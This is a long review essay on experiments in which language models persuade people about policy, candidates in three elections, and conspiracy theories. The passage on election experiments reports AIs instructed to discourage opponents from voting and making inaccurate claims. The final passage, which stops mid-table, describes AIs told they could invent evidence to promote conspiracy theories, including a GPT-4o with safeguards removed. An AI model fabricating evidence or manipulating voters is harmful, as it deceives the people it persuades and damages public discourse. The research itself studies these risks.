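Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims would help. Perhaps each claim is a small piece of evidence, as in the updating formula, which weighs a message against what a person already knows. The formula also predicts diminishing returns, since each step toward the message's position leaves less distance to cover. If claims work this way, people who know a lot should need many more of them to move the same distance.

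Another possibility is that most claims do nothing, but a longer list is more likely to include the one that a particular person finds convincing. If each claim has a probability q of being convincing, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.05, the chance is 46% after 12 claims and 85% after 37. On this account, a model that could identify the right claim would need far fewer. The small benefit from personalization is some evidence against this account, though age, party and a short written explanation may not be enough to identify the right claim.

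People may also take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining each one. This would be the peripheral route of the elaboration likelihood model, in which people who aren't thinking hard rely on simple cues. Or the claims may arrive too fast for people to think of objections. Participants did little checking. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

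If people had been persuaded without much thought, their new attitudes should have faded faster. But months later, the share of the effect that remained was at least as large for AI as for human persuaders, which counts somewhat against both of these accounts. A direct test would keep the length and speed of messages fixed and vary the number and quality of their claims. Twenty weak claims should be persuasive if people only notice the number of claims, but unpersuasive if they weigh each one.

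### Opinions people care about

*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) reports experiments on deeply held opinions. A language model asked participants about one such opinion and the belief they considered central to it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read a factual argument against that belief, an argument against a relevant belief they had not mentioned, or an unrelated text. For example, someone who opposes a new housing estate mainly because they expect it to cause flooding might read an argument that it won't cause flooding, or one that it won't increase traffic.

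Both kinds of argument weakened the beliefs they attacked, and those beliefs were still weaker a week later. But attacking the central belief changed people's overall opinion more, and the change lasted better. This may help explain why fact-checks often correct a belief without affecting the attitude it seems to support. It also suggests that some considerations behind an attitude matter much more to it than others.

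The experiments also show that facts can change deeply held opinions. But they compared two ways of arguing against such opinions, so they can't show how much harder deeply held opinions are to change than loosely held ones.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why aiming at a central belief helped when personalization did so little in the British experiments. The British experiments compared personalization with an ordinary conversation, in which people could state their objections and the model could answer them, so even a model without personal information could find out what mattered to someone. A written argument can't be adjusted in this way. The experiments on central beliefs also used a comparison argument about something the person had not mentioned, which is easier to beat than the best general argument.

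Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailored messages with general ones directly. They chose two divisive American issues, immigration and the role of teachers' personal political views in the classroom, with about 1,800 participants for each. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways:

- a single general message
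- a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which encouraged people to find their own reasons to change

All four methods that Argyle and colleagues tested changed attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Tailoring and conversation had no clear advantage, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points. The researchers had expected each method to work better than the one before it, because tailoring would make the arguments fit the person and conversation would make people think harder. People whose opinions became more moderate did not reliably become more respectful of those who disagreed with them.

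The results for conversation conflict with the British results, in which conversation added about 3 percentage points or more. GPT-4 was an older model and may have made poorer use of the extra turns. If persuasion depends on claims, a conversation should have an advantage over the message only when it contains more claims.

Effects of 2.5 to 4 pp are also well below the British average of 9.4 pp, as the psychology of attitude strength predicts for issues people have argued about for years. But the two sets of experiments also differed in country, model and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

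An issue can matter a lot to someone who has no firm opinion about it. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked some participants to name a real decision in their own lives. GPT-4.1 turned it into a statement such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role", and GPT-5 argued for or against it, depending on which way the person leaned. Across 106 such conversations, GPT-5 changed people's agreement more than a control conversation did. Personal importance didn't make people immune to persuasion, but people who bring up a decision have often not yet made it. A better test would be to argue with people about a decision they made last month and are happy with.

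### Who gives way

Moore and colleagues also asked people to rate their agreement after every message from the AI. They sorted 84 people by the pattern of their ratings. Of these, 44 barely changed their ratings, shifting by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 40 shifted by an average of 0.44. Most of that larger change came early, and some of it reversed before the conversation ended. A moderate average effect may therefore combine large changes in some people with almost none in others.

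The method always divides people into the number of groups the researchers ask for, so the two groups may not be sharply distinct. The larger shifts also include some regression to the mean, because the AI always argued against the side a person had started on, but a shift of 0.44 is too large to be mostly noise. The people who barely moved may have held firmer views, been given worse arguments, or paid less attention.

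In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics of participants and found that only two reliably changed AI's lead over human persuaders: starting attitude and knowledge of the issue. The lead was smaller among people who started closer to AI's position. It was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 percentage points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

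The second result concerns the difference between AI's effect and that of human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether knowledge protects people from AI. Suppose AI moves people who know little by 14 pp and humans move them by 7, giving AI a lead of 7.0 pp. That lead would fall to 5.4 pp if AI also moved well-informed people by 14 pp and humans moved them by 8.6, although knowledge would then give no protection against AI. It would also fall to 5.4 pp if AI moved well-informed people by 10 pp and humans moved them by 4.6, in which case knowledge would protect against both.

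The lead can also shrink because people who start near AI's position have less room to move on the scale. If they have half as far to go, and this halves every persuader's effect, a lead of 8 percentage points becomes 4. This could explain much of the result for starting attitude. It could explain part of the result for knowledge only if well-informed people tended to start closer to AI's position.

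*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that written messages shifted opinions by about 2 to 4 points. The shifts were larger among people who already somewhat supported the policy than among opponents, even though opponents had more room to move. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that some people resist a message because it contradicts their view.

In experiments with spoken conversations, the persuasive effect of AI has varied by topic and by person. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and his colleagues had AI agents phone about 4,300 Americans and argue about government spending on either defence or aid to the poor. *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report on the study in the Russian newspaper Век, describes calls of two or three minutes in which GPT-4o asked for a person's opinion and then argued for the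 opposite. On average, people moved toward the AI's position.

*Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that randomly gave the AI a male or female voice. The voice's gender made no overall difference to how persuasive the AI was, but in an exploratory analysis, female voices were somewhat less persuasive when arguing for positions that conflict with gender stereotypes. People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women were more open to changing their minds than men.

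Views on aid to the poor may be firmer because people know the subject from their own lives or see it as a moral question. The AI may also have had better arguments about defence. Women's greater openness is equally hard to interpret, because gender is correlated with many other differences. To show that attitude strength explains either result, researchers would need to measure how certain people were and how much they cared before the call, then check whether the differences between topics and between men and women disappeared after accounting for both.

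### What the strength predictions get right

The evidence supports the prediction that people change their minds readily on most policy questions. They were also persuaded mainly by information, as expected if their existing views rest on little knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research, not involving AI, in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. But they also cite experiments in which new information changed people's views by similar amounts almost regardless of their starting beliefs or background. If that is also true of persuasion by AI, how strongly people hold their views may matter less than psychologists expect, at least on policy.

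The results fit the elaboration likelihood model less well. The model predicts that getting people to think about good arguments will increase persuasion, but neither of the two kinds of conversation that Argyle and colleagues designed to encourage such thinking clearly beat a single message. It is also unclear whether the success of fast, dense messages supports the model, because people may have weighed the claims or merely been impressed by how many there were.

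In the British experiments, information persuaded people more than storytelling or moral reframing did across hundreds of issues. This is strong evidence against the general claim, sometimes made by the model's critics, that facts cannot compete with identity and emotion in politics. But those averages don't show whether facts work less well on attitudes that rest on feelings, as Fabrigar and Petty found with the lemphur, a fictional animal. Moore and colleagues found that people whose opinions changed a lot had tended to receive more emotional messages. Researchers could test whether these results conflict by measuring, before the conversation, whether each attitude rests on feelings or beliefs.

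The experiments provide the least evidence about certainty and importance, although these are central to the theory. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about both and used the answers to personalize some of the models, but their published analyses don't compare the effect of AI on confident and unconfident people. Their data cover tens of thousands of participants and include a control group, so they could be used to test whether confident people change their views less than others who start at the same point on the scale. Studying ambivalence would require new data, because the three agreement ratings in these experiments cannot detect it.

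## Party loyalty and group identity

People can change their minds about rail fares without upsetting anyone, but changing their minds about abortion or gun control may put them at odds with their friends, their family and the party they have always voted for. Many psychologists think people protect beliefs like these because holding them signals membership of a group. If so, a chatbot that easily shifts opinions on ordinary policies should have far more trouble shifting party loyalty.

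### How group membership could protect a belief

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues named this process in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007). They argued that people depend on their groups for friendship, support and self-respect, and that some beliefs become signs of membership. Kahan later argued that a person who is wrong about climate change does almost no harm to the climate, because one vote hardly matters, but may lose friends by disagreeing with everyone they know. So it can be sensible to believe what one's group believes, and people who reason well should be especially good at finding grounds for those beliefs.

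Jay Van Bavel and Andrea Pereira set out a broader account in *The Partisan Brain* (2018). Their identity-based model rests on these premises:

- A party is a social group, and belonging to it meets needs such as companionship, status and a sense of moral purpose.
- People also want their beliefs to be accurate.
- When these goals conflict, people adopt the belief that is worth more to them overall.
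- Identity can affect what people notice and remember, as well as the conclusions they draw.

One simple way to write the trade-off is

value of a belief = a × accuracy + i × identity

where accuracy is how likely the belief seems to be true, identity is how well it fits the group, and a and i are how much the person cares about each. Suppose a party member thinks there is a 30% chance that the party is right about a tax. With a = 1 and i = 0.5, the party's position is worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and the opposite view is worth 0.7, so they keep the party's position. If a chatbot cuts the 30% to 20%, the values become 0.7 and 0.8, and they switch. Unlike the updating formula, in which every trusted argument moves people a little, this one has a threshold. Arguments may seem to do nothing until they outweigh the benefits of agreeing with the group.

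Some evidence supports a trade-off of this kind. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues offered Americans small payments for correct answers to factual questions on which the parties disagree. The payments closed more than half of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Perhaps the money made people care more about accuracy, or perhaps many already knew the right answer and had given a wrong one to support their party. If the second explanation is right, identity affects what people tell researchers more than what they believe.

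### Evidence that party comes first

Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003) is the classic demonstration of party influence. He asked liberal and conservative students to judge a welfare policy that was very generous, paying a family about $800 a month, or very strict, paying about $250. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the policy, they mostly followed their party, even when this meant liberals backed the strict policy or conservatives the generous one. They said the details of the policy had persuaded them.

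But a party label is also information. Someone who usually agrees with their party can reasonably infer that they would agree with it about welfare if they knew more. People should rely on the label less when they have plenty of other information, and Bullock tested this in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). When he gave people a detailed description of a policy, the policy's content affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did.

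The best-known evidence that skilled reasoners are more biased comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), by Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues. They tested about 1,100 American adults on their skill with numbers, then showed them the results of an invented study. One version was about a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
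| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. The cream still looks effective because 223, the number of users who got better, is the biggest number in the table. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some people, which reversed the correct answer.

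People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. They were about 45 percentage points more likely to find a correct answer that suited their politics than one that didn't, compared with about 25 points for people who were worse with numbers.

Replications have weakened the claim that numerical ability makes partisans more biased. Emil Persson and colleagues failed to reproduce the original result in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (2021). Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) then found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Partisans of all abilities may still read data in their own favour.

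Even a bias toward agreeable answers does not have to come from group identity. Someone with good reason to think that gun bans reduce crime also has good reason to double-check a table that seems to show the opposite. Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand made this objection in *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). Democrats and Republicans differ in their prior beliefs as well as their loyalties, so either could explain a difference in how they read a table.

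### Evidence that partisans respond to arguments

Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) makes the strongest case against the idea that people resist information to protect their group identity. Drawing on many survey experiments, he argues that information moves people on both sides in the same direction and by similar, usually small, amounts. If an argument for a policy moves opponents from 30 to 35 on a 100-point scale of support, and supporters from 70 to 75, the two sides are still 40 points apart. They may seem to have ignored the argument, although both moved equally in response to it.

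Coppock's view conflicts with a 1979 study in which students read mixed evidence about the death penalty and reported that their views had become more extreme. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people information about gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty in three large experiments, and found no sign that people's views shifted in the opposite direction. People can dislike an argument and rate it as weak but still move a little toward its conclusion.

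Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand tested party loyalty more directly in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023). They showed 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some also learned that the leader of their own party, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. Learning the leader's position often changed attitudes more than the arguments did, but it did not make the arguments noticeably less effective.

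Cohen's results are compatible with this. Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by 5 points and a party leader's opposition lowers it by 8. If the two effects add up, support falls by 3 points among people who receive both. The argument still had its full effect, since support would have fallen by 8 without it, but the net drop could look as if loyalty had blocked the argument. Identity-protective cognition would mean that the leader's opposition also shrinks the argument's 5-point effect.

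Coppock's claim is about information, which he treats separately from cues about what a group believes. His evidence is also mostly about policy opinions, which people can change without changing sides. In 2020, Florida voted for Trump, but about 61% of its voters also approved a $15 minimum wage, which his party mostly opposed. Changing their vote is harder for partisans than changing a policy opinion, and leaving the party is harder still.

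### Candidates in three elections

In the largest test of AI's effect on candidate preferences, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025) ran experiments during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly favouring one main candidate) to 100 (strongly favouring the other), then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for a randomly chosen candidate.

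In the American experiment, half of the participants discussed the policy issue that mattered most to them, and half discussed the personal quality they valued most in a candidate. All participants in Canada and Poland discussed policy. The researchers told the AI to be polite and factual, and usually gave it the participant's preference and reasons. The AI often argued that its candidate already agreed with the participant. For instance, it told one person who was worried about open borders that Harris favoured legal immigration and better border technology. People can reconsider a candidate in response to an argument like this without giving up their own values.

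The election experiments had no neutral conversation, so the main effect is the difference between people who talked to opposing AIs. The Canadian and Polish figures in the table are for the standard instructions unless stated otherwise.

| | US | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the whole experiment | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Gap in candidate preference (points) | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
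| 95% interval | 2.0 to 3.7 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Gap when told to avoid facts | Not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Gap in intended vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski (pp) | 3.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Gap in intended vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki (pp) | 2.2 | 9.8 | 6.3 |

A 10-point gap between opposing AIs means that each moved people by about 5 points. The British policy experiments measured their average effect of 9.4 percentage points against a control group, so the comparable figure for candidates is about 5 points in Canada and Poland and about 1.4 in the United States. Even 1.4 points could matter in a close race, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But a paid conversation about politics demands much more of people than an advertisement does.

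AI chatbots promoting a candidate seemed to sway that candidate's opponents more than supporters. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that a pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, a pro-Trump AI moved Harris supporters more than two points toward Trump. Voters who already supported the AI's candidate became only slightly more favourable.

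Some of the difference between opponents and supporters is an artefact. Many supporters started at or near the end of the scale, and regression to the mean pulls both camps toward the middle, which inflates the apparent effect on opponents and shrinks it for supporters. The published regression results imply a drift of roughly 1 point for Americans and perhaps 3 or 4 for Canadians. Comparing the effects of opposing AIs avoids this problem.

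The researchers also told each AI to encourage Americans who already preferred its candidate to vote, and to discourage those who preferred the other one. Each AI raised the rated chance of voting among its candidate's supporters by about 2.5 points, though most of them had already said they were certain to vote. Neither had a reliable effect on the other candidate's supporters.

Candidate preferences moved more than feelings about the parties. In the American experiment, whether people talked to the pro-Harris or the pro-Trump AI made no measurable difference to their warmth toward Democrats or Republicans. Both estimates were close to zero, with intervals no wider than about one point on either side. In Canada, a conversation with a party's AI left people 2 to 4 points warmer toward that party than a conversation with its rival's. Poles were about 5 points warmer toward the voters of the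 candidate their AI had supported. The American result is consistent with people reconsidering a candidate without changing their party loyalty.

### Arguing without facts

Lin and colleagues found that AIs in Canada and Poland were less persuasive when told to avoid facts and evidence. The gap between the effects of opposing AIs fell by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. Telling the Polish AI not to tailor its arguments to the person made no reliable difference. The result for facts is at odds with theories of identity protection, which imply that unwelcome facts should do little to persuade partisans and that stories or appeals to shared values should do better.

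The instruction forbade counterevidence, alternative explanations and appeals to reason as well as facts, and one referee called it "extremely lobotomizing". In one example, the AI compared Mark Carney's handling of the economy to a captain steering a ship and a gardener tending a garden. The experiment shows that vague metaphors persuade less than specific arguments, but a good storyteller might be more persuasive than this AI was.

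The AIs' claims also didn't have to be true to persuade people. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that AIs supporting the more right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, but were not reliably more persuasive. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the replies to referees published with the paper, the researchers argue that their findings contradict theories of politically motivated reasoning. The findings do contradict the strong version, in which partisans ignore unwelcome evidence or move away from it. In a weaker version, identity only reduces the effect of evidence. That version predicts small effects in the contest where loyalties are strongest, which may be what happened in the United States.

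### The psychedelics measure

In the week before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues also tested an issue with weaker ties to party. About 500 people in Massachusetts rated their support for Question 4, a proposal to legalize and regulate some psychedelics. The researchers split them by initial rating into strong opponents (below 20 out of 100), strong supporters (above 80), and everyone in between.

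Compared with a control conversation, an AI arguing for the measure raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points (interval 6.0 to 23.7), and an AI arguing against it lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points (interval 2.3 to 8.9). People in the middle talked to an AI arguing either for or against the measure, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart, or about 11 points in each direction. The results for strong opponents and supporters are more trustworthy than the election results for opposing camps, because comparison with a control group removes the effect of regression to the mean.

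People with extreme views were clearly not immune to persuasion. The difference between strong opponents and strong supporters is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests, and there were only 99 strong opponents.

The conversations had less effect on related views. Among people in the middle, the gap between the two AIs was 16.1 points for legalizing psychedelics in general and 8.9 points for legalizing drugs more broadly. The conversations had no reliable effect on their views about cannabis. Many people probably already had a settled opinion about cannabis, which had been legal in Massachusetts for years, or they may have seen little connection between it and psychedelics.

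### How much of the candidate effect lasted

The researchers contacted the American participants again an average of 41 days after the election conversations, and 84% responded. They used each person's immediate change in preference to predict how much their preference at follow-up differed from their original one. The slope was 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.44), so they concluded that about a third of the effect lasted. When they assumed that everyone who didn't respond had returned to their original view, the slope was 0.25.

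This method tracks changes of every kind, including changes away from the AI's candidate. Writing about their most important issue may lead someone to shift their preference whichever AI they talk to. If that shift lasts, it counts toward the slope, although the AI's arguments didn't cause it. Lin and colleagues supported the method with simulations, but in these the treatment caused all the immediate change. In real data, random error in the ratings pulls the slope down, so 0.34 could overestimate or underestimate lasting persuasion.

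Comparing the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids this ambiguity but needs much more data. By that comparison, about 26% of the original gap remained, which is less than one point and could have been zero. People who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump AI (interval 0.4 to 5.5), but the groups did not differ in the share who said they would vote for Trump. The evidence for a lasting effect on American candidate preferences is thin.

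### Why the American effect was smaller

People's tendency to protect their group identity would explain why AI persuaded Americans so little on Harris and Trump and so much on psychedelics. But the experiments also differed in other ways, some of which are easier to rule out as explanations than others.

The choice of topic explains only a small part of why the effect was smaller in the United States. Among Americans who discussed policy instead of personality, the gap between opposing AIs was about 3.8 points, still far below the 10 points in Canada and Poland. The American AI may also have been less persuasive because it praised its candidate to opponents while discouraging them from voting. Lin and colleagues dropped the goal of discouraging voting in the later experiments, so its effect is unknown.

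Better models might explain part of the difference between countries, since the Canadian and Polish experiments took place months later, but they are unlikely to be the main reason. The AI in the psychedelics experiment moved strong opponents by about 15 points in late 2024. That experiment also took place just before polling day, so an approaching election does not by itself make people hard to persuade. Average trust in AI does not explain the pattern either, because it was lowest in Canada, at 42 out of 100, compared with 54 in the United States and 58 in Poland.

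The scale could hide some movement, because many Americans started at exactly 0 or 100. Someone who detests Trump and comes to detest him slightly less may still choose the same end of the scale. The question about voting is a useful check because it doesn't depend on such small movements, and it also showed smaller effects in the United States.

Prior information is a more serious alternative to identity as an explanation. By 2024, Americans had been hearing about Trump almost daily for nine years, so a few more facts should have added little to what they knew. In the updating formula, extensive prior information produces the same resistance as strong loyalty. The pro-Harris AI's greater success with opponents fits this explanation, because voters knew less about Harris. The other countries offer less support. In Poland, Rafał Trzaskowski was mayor of Warsaw and had narrowly lost the previous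 presidential election, while Karol Nawrocki was running for office for the first time, yet the AIs moved people about 5 points toward each candidate. This is a weak test, because each AI compared the two candidates and could provide new information about both.

The number of parties may matter more than the candidates' fame. Judging by the regression results, about 90% of the Americans intended to vote for Harris or Trump after the conversation, and about 80% of the Canadians for one of the two main parties, but only about half of the Poles for Trzaskowski or Nawrocki in the first round. All of them still had to place themselves on a scale between the two leading candidates. A Pole who supported someone else could move along that scale without being disloyal to their own candidate. The larger effect in Poland may therefore come partly from people with no loyalty to either leading candidate,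 which is consistent with identity making loyal supporters harder to persuade.

The American data could be used to test more directly whether identity protects preferences, because before the conversation participants rated how important their political beliefs were to their identity. If identity does protect them, people who gave high ratings should have moved less than others with the same starting preference and similar interest in politics. An exploratory analysis in the replies to referees found smaller effects among people more involved in politics, but such people probably have both stronger loyalties and more information.

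An experiment using Cohen's method could separate these explanations. Researchers could describe an unfamiliar ballot measure and randomly tell people that their party supports it, that their party opposes it, or nothing about the parties. An AI would then argue for or against the measure, or have a neutral conversation for comparison. Everyone would start with equally little information, so if the AI had less effect when it argued against the party's position, loyalty would be the likely cause. If the party label shifted opinions without reducing the effect of the arguments, as Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found, the case for identity protection would be much weaker.

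### A machine instead of a rival partisan

People may be less defensive with an AI than with someone from the other party, because it has no visible party affiliation and they can concede a point to it in private without social consequences. Lin and colleagues also told their American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. Nature Asia reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but according to the paper's supplement, they were told that the conversation was for studying how humans and AI interact, and learned the AI's instructions only afterwards. Participants may therefore have accepted arguments that they would have discounted from a campaign.

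The AI's politeness may also have helped. It began by acknowledging people's views and stayed polite when they disagreed, which rival partisans often fail to do. In Poland, an AI given no instruction except to persuade used much the same polite, factual style and was not reliably less effective. Vargiu and Nai take the results as a hopeful sign that civility and facts still matter in politics. But the experiments didn't compare a polite AI with a rude one, so they can't show how much civility contributed.

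Other evidence suggests that being a machine is not a large advantage in itself. The replies to referees cite two experiments that presented persuasive messages or partners as either human or AI and found no significant difference in how much beliefs changed. AI also beat human persuaders in the 2026 British experiments, where participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

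An unspecified human is not the same as a member of the rival party, so to test whether a machine avoids group defensiveness, researchers would have to give people the same arguments but attribute them to a neutral AI, a fellow partisan, a rival partisan, or an AI built by the rival party. If neutrality is the main advantage, the rival party's AI should do about as badly as a rival partisan. The test with the rival party's AI is also the closest to a real campaign, where voters may know who is paying for the chatbot.

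## Conspiracy beliefs

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the work of people acting together in secret, usually for bad ends. Familiar examples include the claims that NASA faked the Moon landings and that the US government carried out the 9/11 attacks. Psychologists have often treated belief in such theories as the standard example of resistance to evidence, so it should be hard for a chatbot to change.

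### Why psychologists expected resistance

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reviews the reasons to expect conspiracy beliefs to resist persuasion. Many psychologists think that conspiracy theories meet needs, since they can make people feel safer, more certain, more in control, or special for knowing what others don't. Believers would lose these benefits if they gave up the theory, so they have a motive to dismiss evidence against it. Some theories also mark membership of a group, which gives people another reason to defend them.

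Conspiracy theories can also absorb counterevidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, shows how:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if there was a plot) / P(evidence if there was no plot)

A government would almost certainly deny a plot whether or not there was one. If a denial is 95% likely when the plot is real and 99% likely when it isn't, someone who is 80% sure of the theory should still be 79% sure after hearing the denial.

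Evidence about a specific point can have a much bigger effect. Suppose someone starts out 50% sure that 9/11 was a plot, then reads that jet fuel can't melt steel. They conclude that the towers were four times as likely to collapse if someone had planted explosives, which makes them 80% sure of a plot. They then learn that steel loses about half its strength far below its melting point. If the collapse now seems equally likely either way, they are back at 50%. They didn't have to trust the government, because the new fact removed the reason for their belief.

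Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier debunking attempts had failed because they were too general. Committed believers often know more details than the people arguing with them, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence. A language model can respond to whatever evidence a particular person brings up.

### Arguing with believers

In two experiments, American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50. They randomly assigned most of the others to three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which they had told to argue against the theory. The control group talked to it about a neutral subject, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

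The conversations took about eight minutes. Compared with the control conversations, they reduced belief by 16.8 points in the first experiment (interval 13.8 to 19.7) and 12.3 points in the second (interval 10.1 to 14.7). Both reductions were about a fifth of people's initial belief. In the first experiment, 27% of people who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not measurably shrunk when the researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months.

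The effect also spread to other theories. Participants' average belief in the well-known theories they already accepted fell by 9.4 points after an argument with the AI and by 3.3 points in the control group. If people held these theories to meet a psychological need, losing one might have made them rely more on the rest.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments, and their belief did not reliably fall. This result is consistent with the AI's success depending on the evidence, but the group was far too small to show that the AI can tell real conspiracies from imaginary ones.

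The paper's main finding looks secure, although the published data contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarizes a warning that the journal *Science* issued about the paper in 2026. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

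These experiments also provide some of the best evidence on whether caring about a belief makes it more resistant to persuasion by AI. The effect was smaller among participants who rated the theory as more important to their understanding of the world. At the highest rating, the effect was 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4), less than half the overall average. People who trusted AI and public institutions less also changed their minds less. A general tendency to believe conspiracy theories made no reliable difference.

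So the theory of attitude strength was right about importance, and the needs-based theories were wrong to predict that facts would achieve almost nothing. A milder version of the needs-based theories could still be true, because people who need a conspiracy theory more may also rate it as important.

### Election fraud and the strongest believers

The belief that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election should be especially hard to change, because it is tied to party. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. One version of the AI answered each person's claims with information, and a second also fitted its arguments to the values the person had described. For comparison, some participants talked to an AI that told them they were wrong without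 giving facts or reasons, and in the second experiment others debated cats versus dogs.

In the first experiment, the information version reduced belief that fraud had changed the result by 3.7 points more than flat contradiction did, and the values version by 2.8 points more. In the second, the information version reduced this belief by 5.1 points more than the debate about pets did. The estimates were lower, at 2.0 to 2.8 points, in the samples the researchers had planned in advance to analyse.

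The information and values versions did not differ significantly. Both used people's own reasoning to try to persuade them, so the comparison did not test facts against values.

Information reduced people's confidence in the specific claim they had written down by 4.4 points, while flat contradiction had no effect. The advantage of information was less clear on the broader question of whether fraud changed the result. In the samples specified in advance, information lowered that belief by 2.8 points and flat contradiction by 3.3. Perhaps some people softened their overall answer just because the AI disagreed with them, but became less confident in their specific claim only when they heard evidence against it.

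All these effects are much smaller than the one in the 2024 experiments, where the AI reduced belief in political conspiracy theories such as election fraud by 10.6 points. Loyalty to Trump during his campaign could explain the difference, but so could four years of hearing arguments about the election. However, AI can reduce belief even in theories with strong links to a group. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report success in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* with theories that have been central to anti-Jewish prejudice for centuries.

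*Dialogues on Democracy* reports that belief in election fraud fell most among the people who had believed in it most strongly. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if the AI affected everyone equally, and people who start at 100 can't score any higher.

The published regression results show roughly how large this drift could be. In the second experiment, each extra 10 points of initial belief predicted only 8.2 extra points afterwards. Someone who started 25 points above the average would therefore drop about 4.5 points more than the average person. For confidence in the specific claim, the extra drop would be almost 9 points. Both drops are at least as large as the AI's average effect. Part of them could be real persuasion, because the results combine people who discussed the election with people who discussed pets.

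For conspiracy theories in general, Costello and colleagues could compare believers who argued with the AI in 2024 to equally strong believers in the control group. The AI's effect followed a U-shaped curve as initial belief increased, rather than growing steadily, and initial belief explained very little of the variation. Strong believers can clearly change their minds, but it's doubtful that they do so more easily than others.

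### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

A chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory may also be able to talk them into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75. An AI then argued for or against the theory. In every experiment except the third, the researchers told the AI it could invent evidence. In fact-checking, 91% of the theories were rated false.

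| Model | Rise in belief when AI argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when AI argued against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
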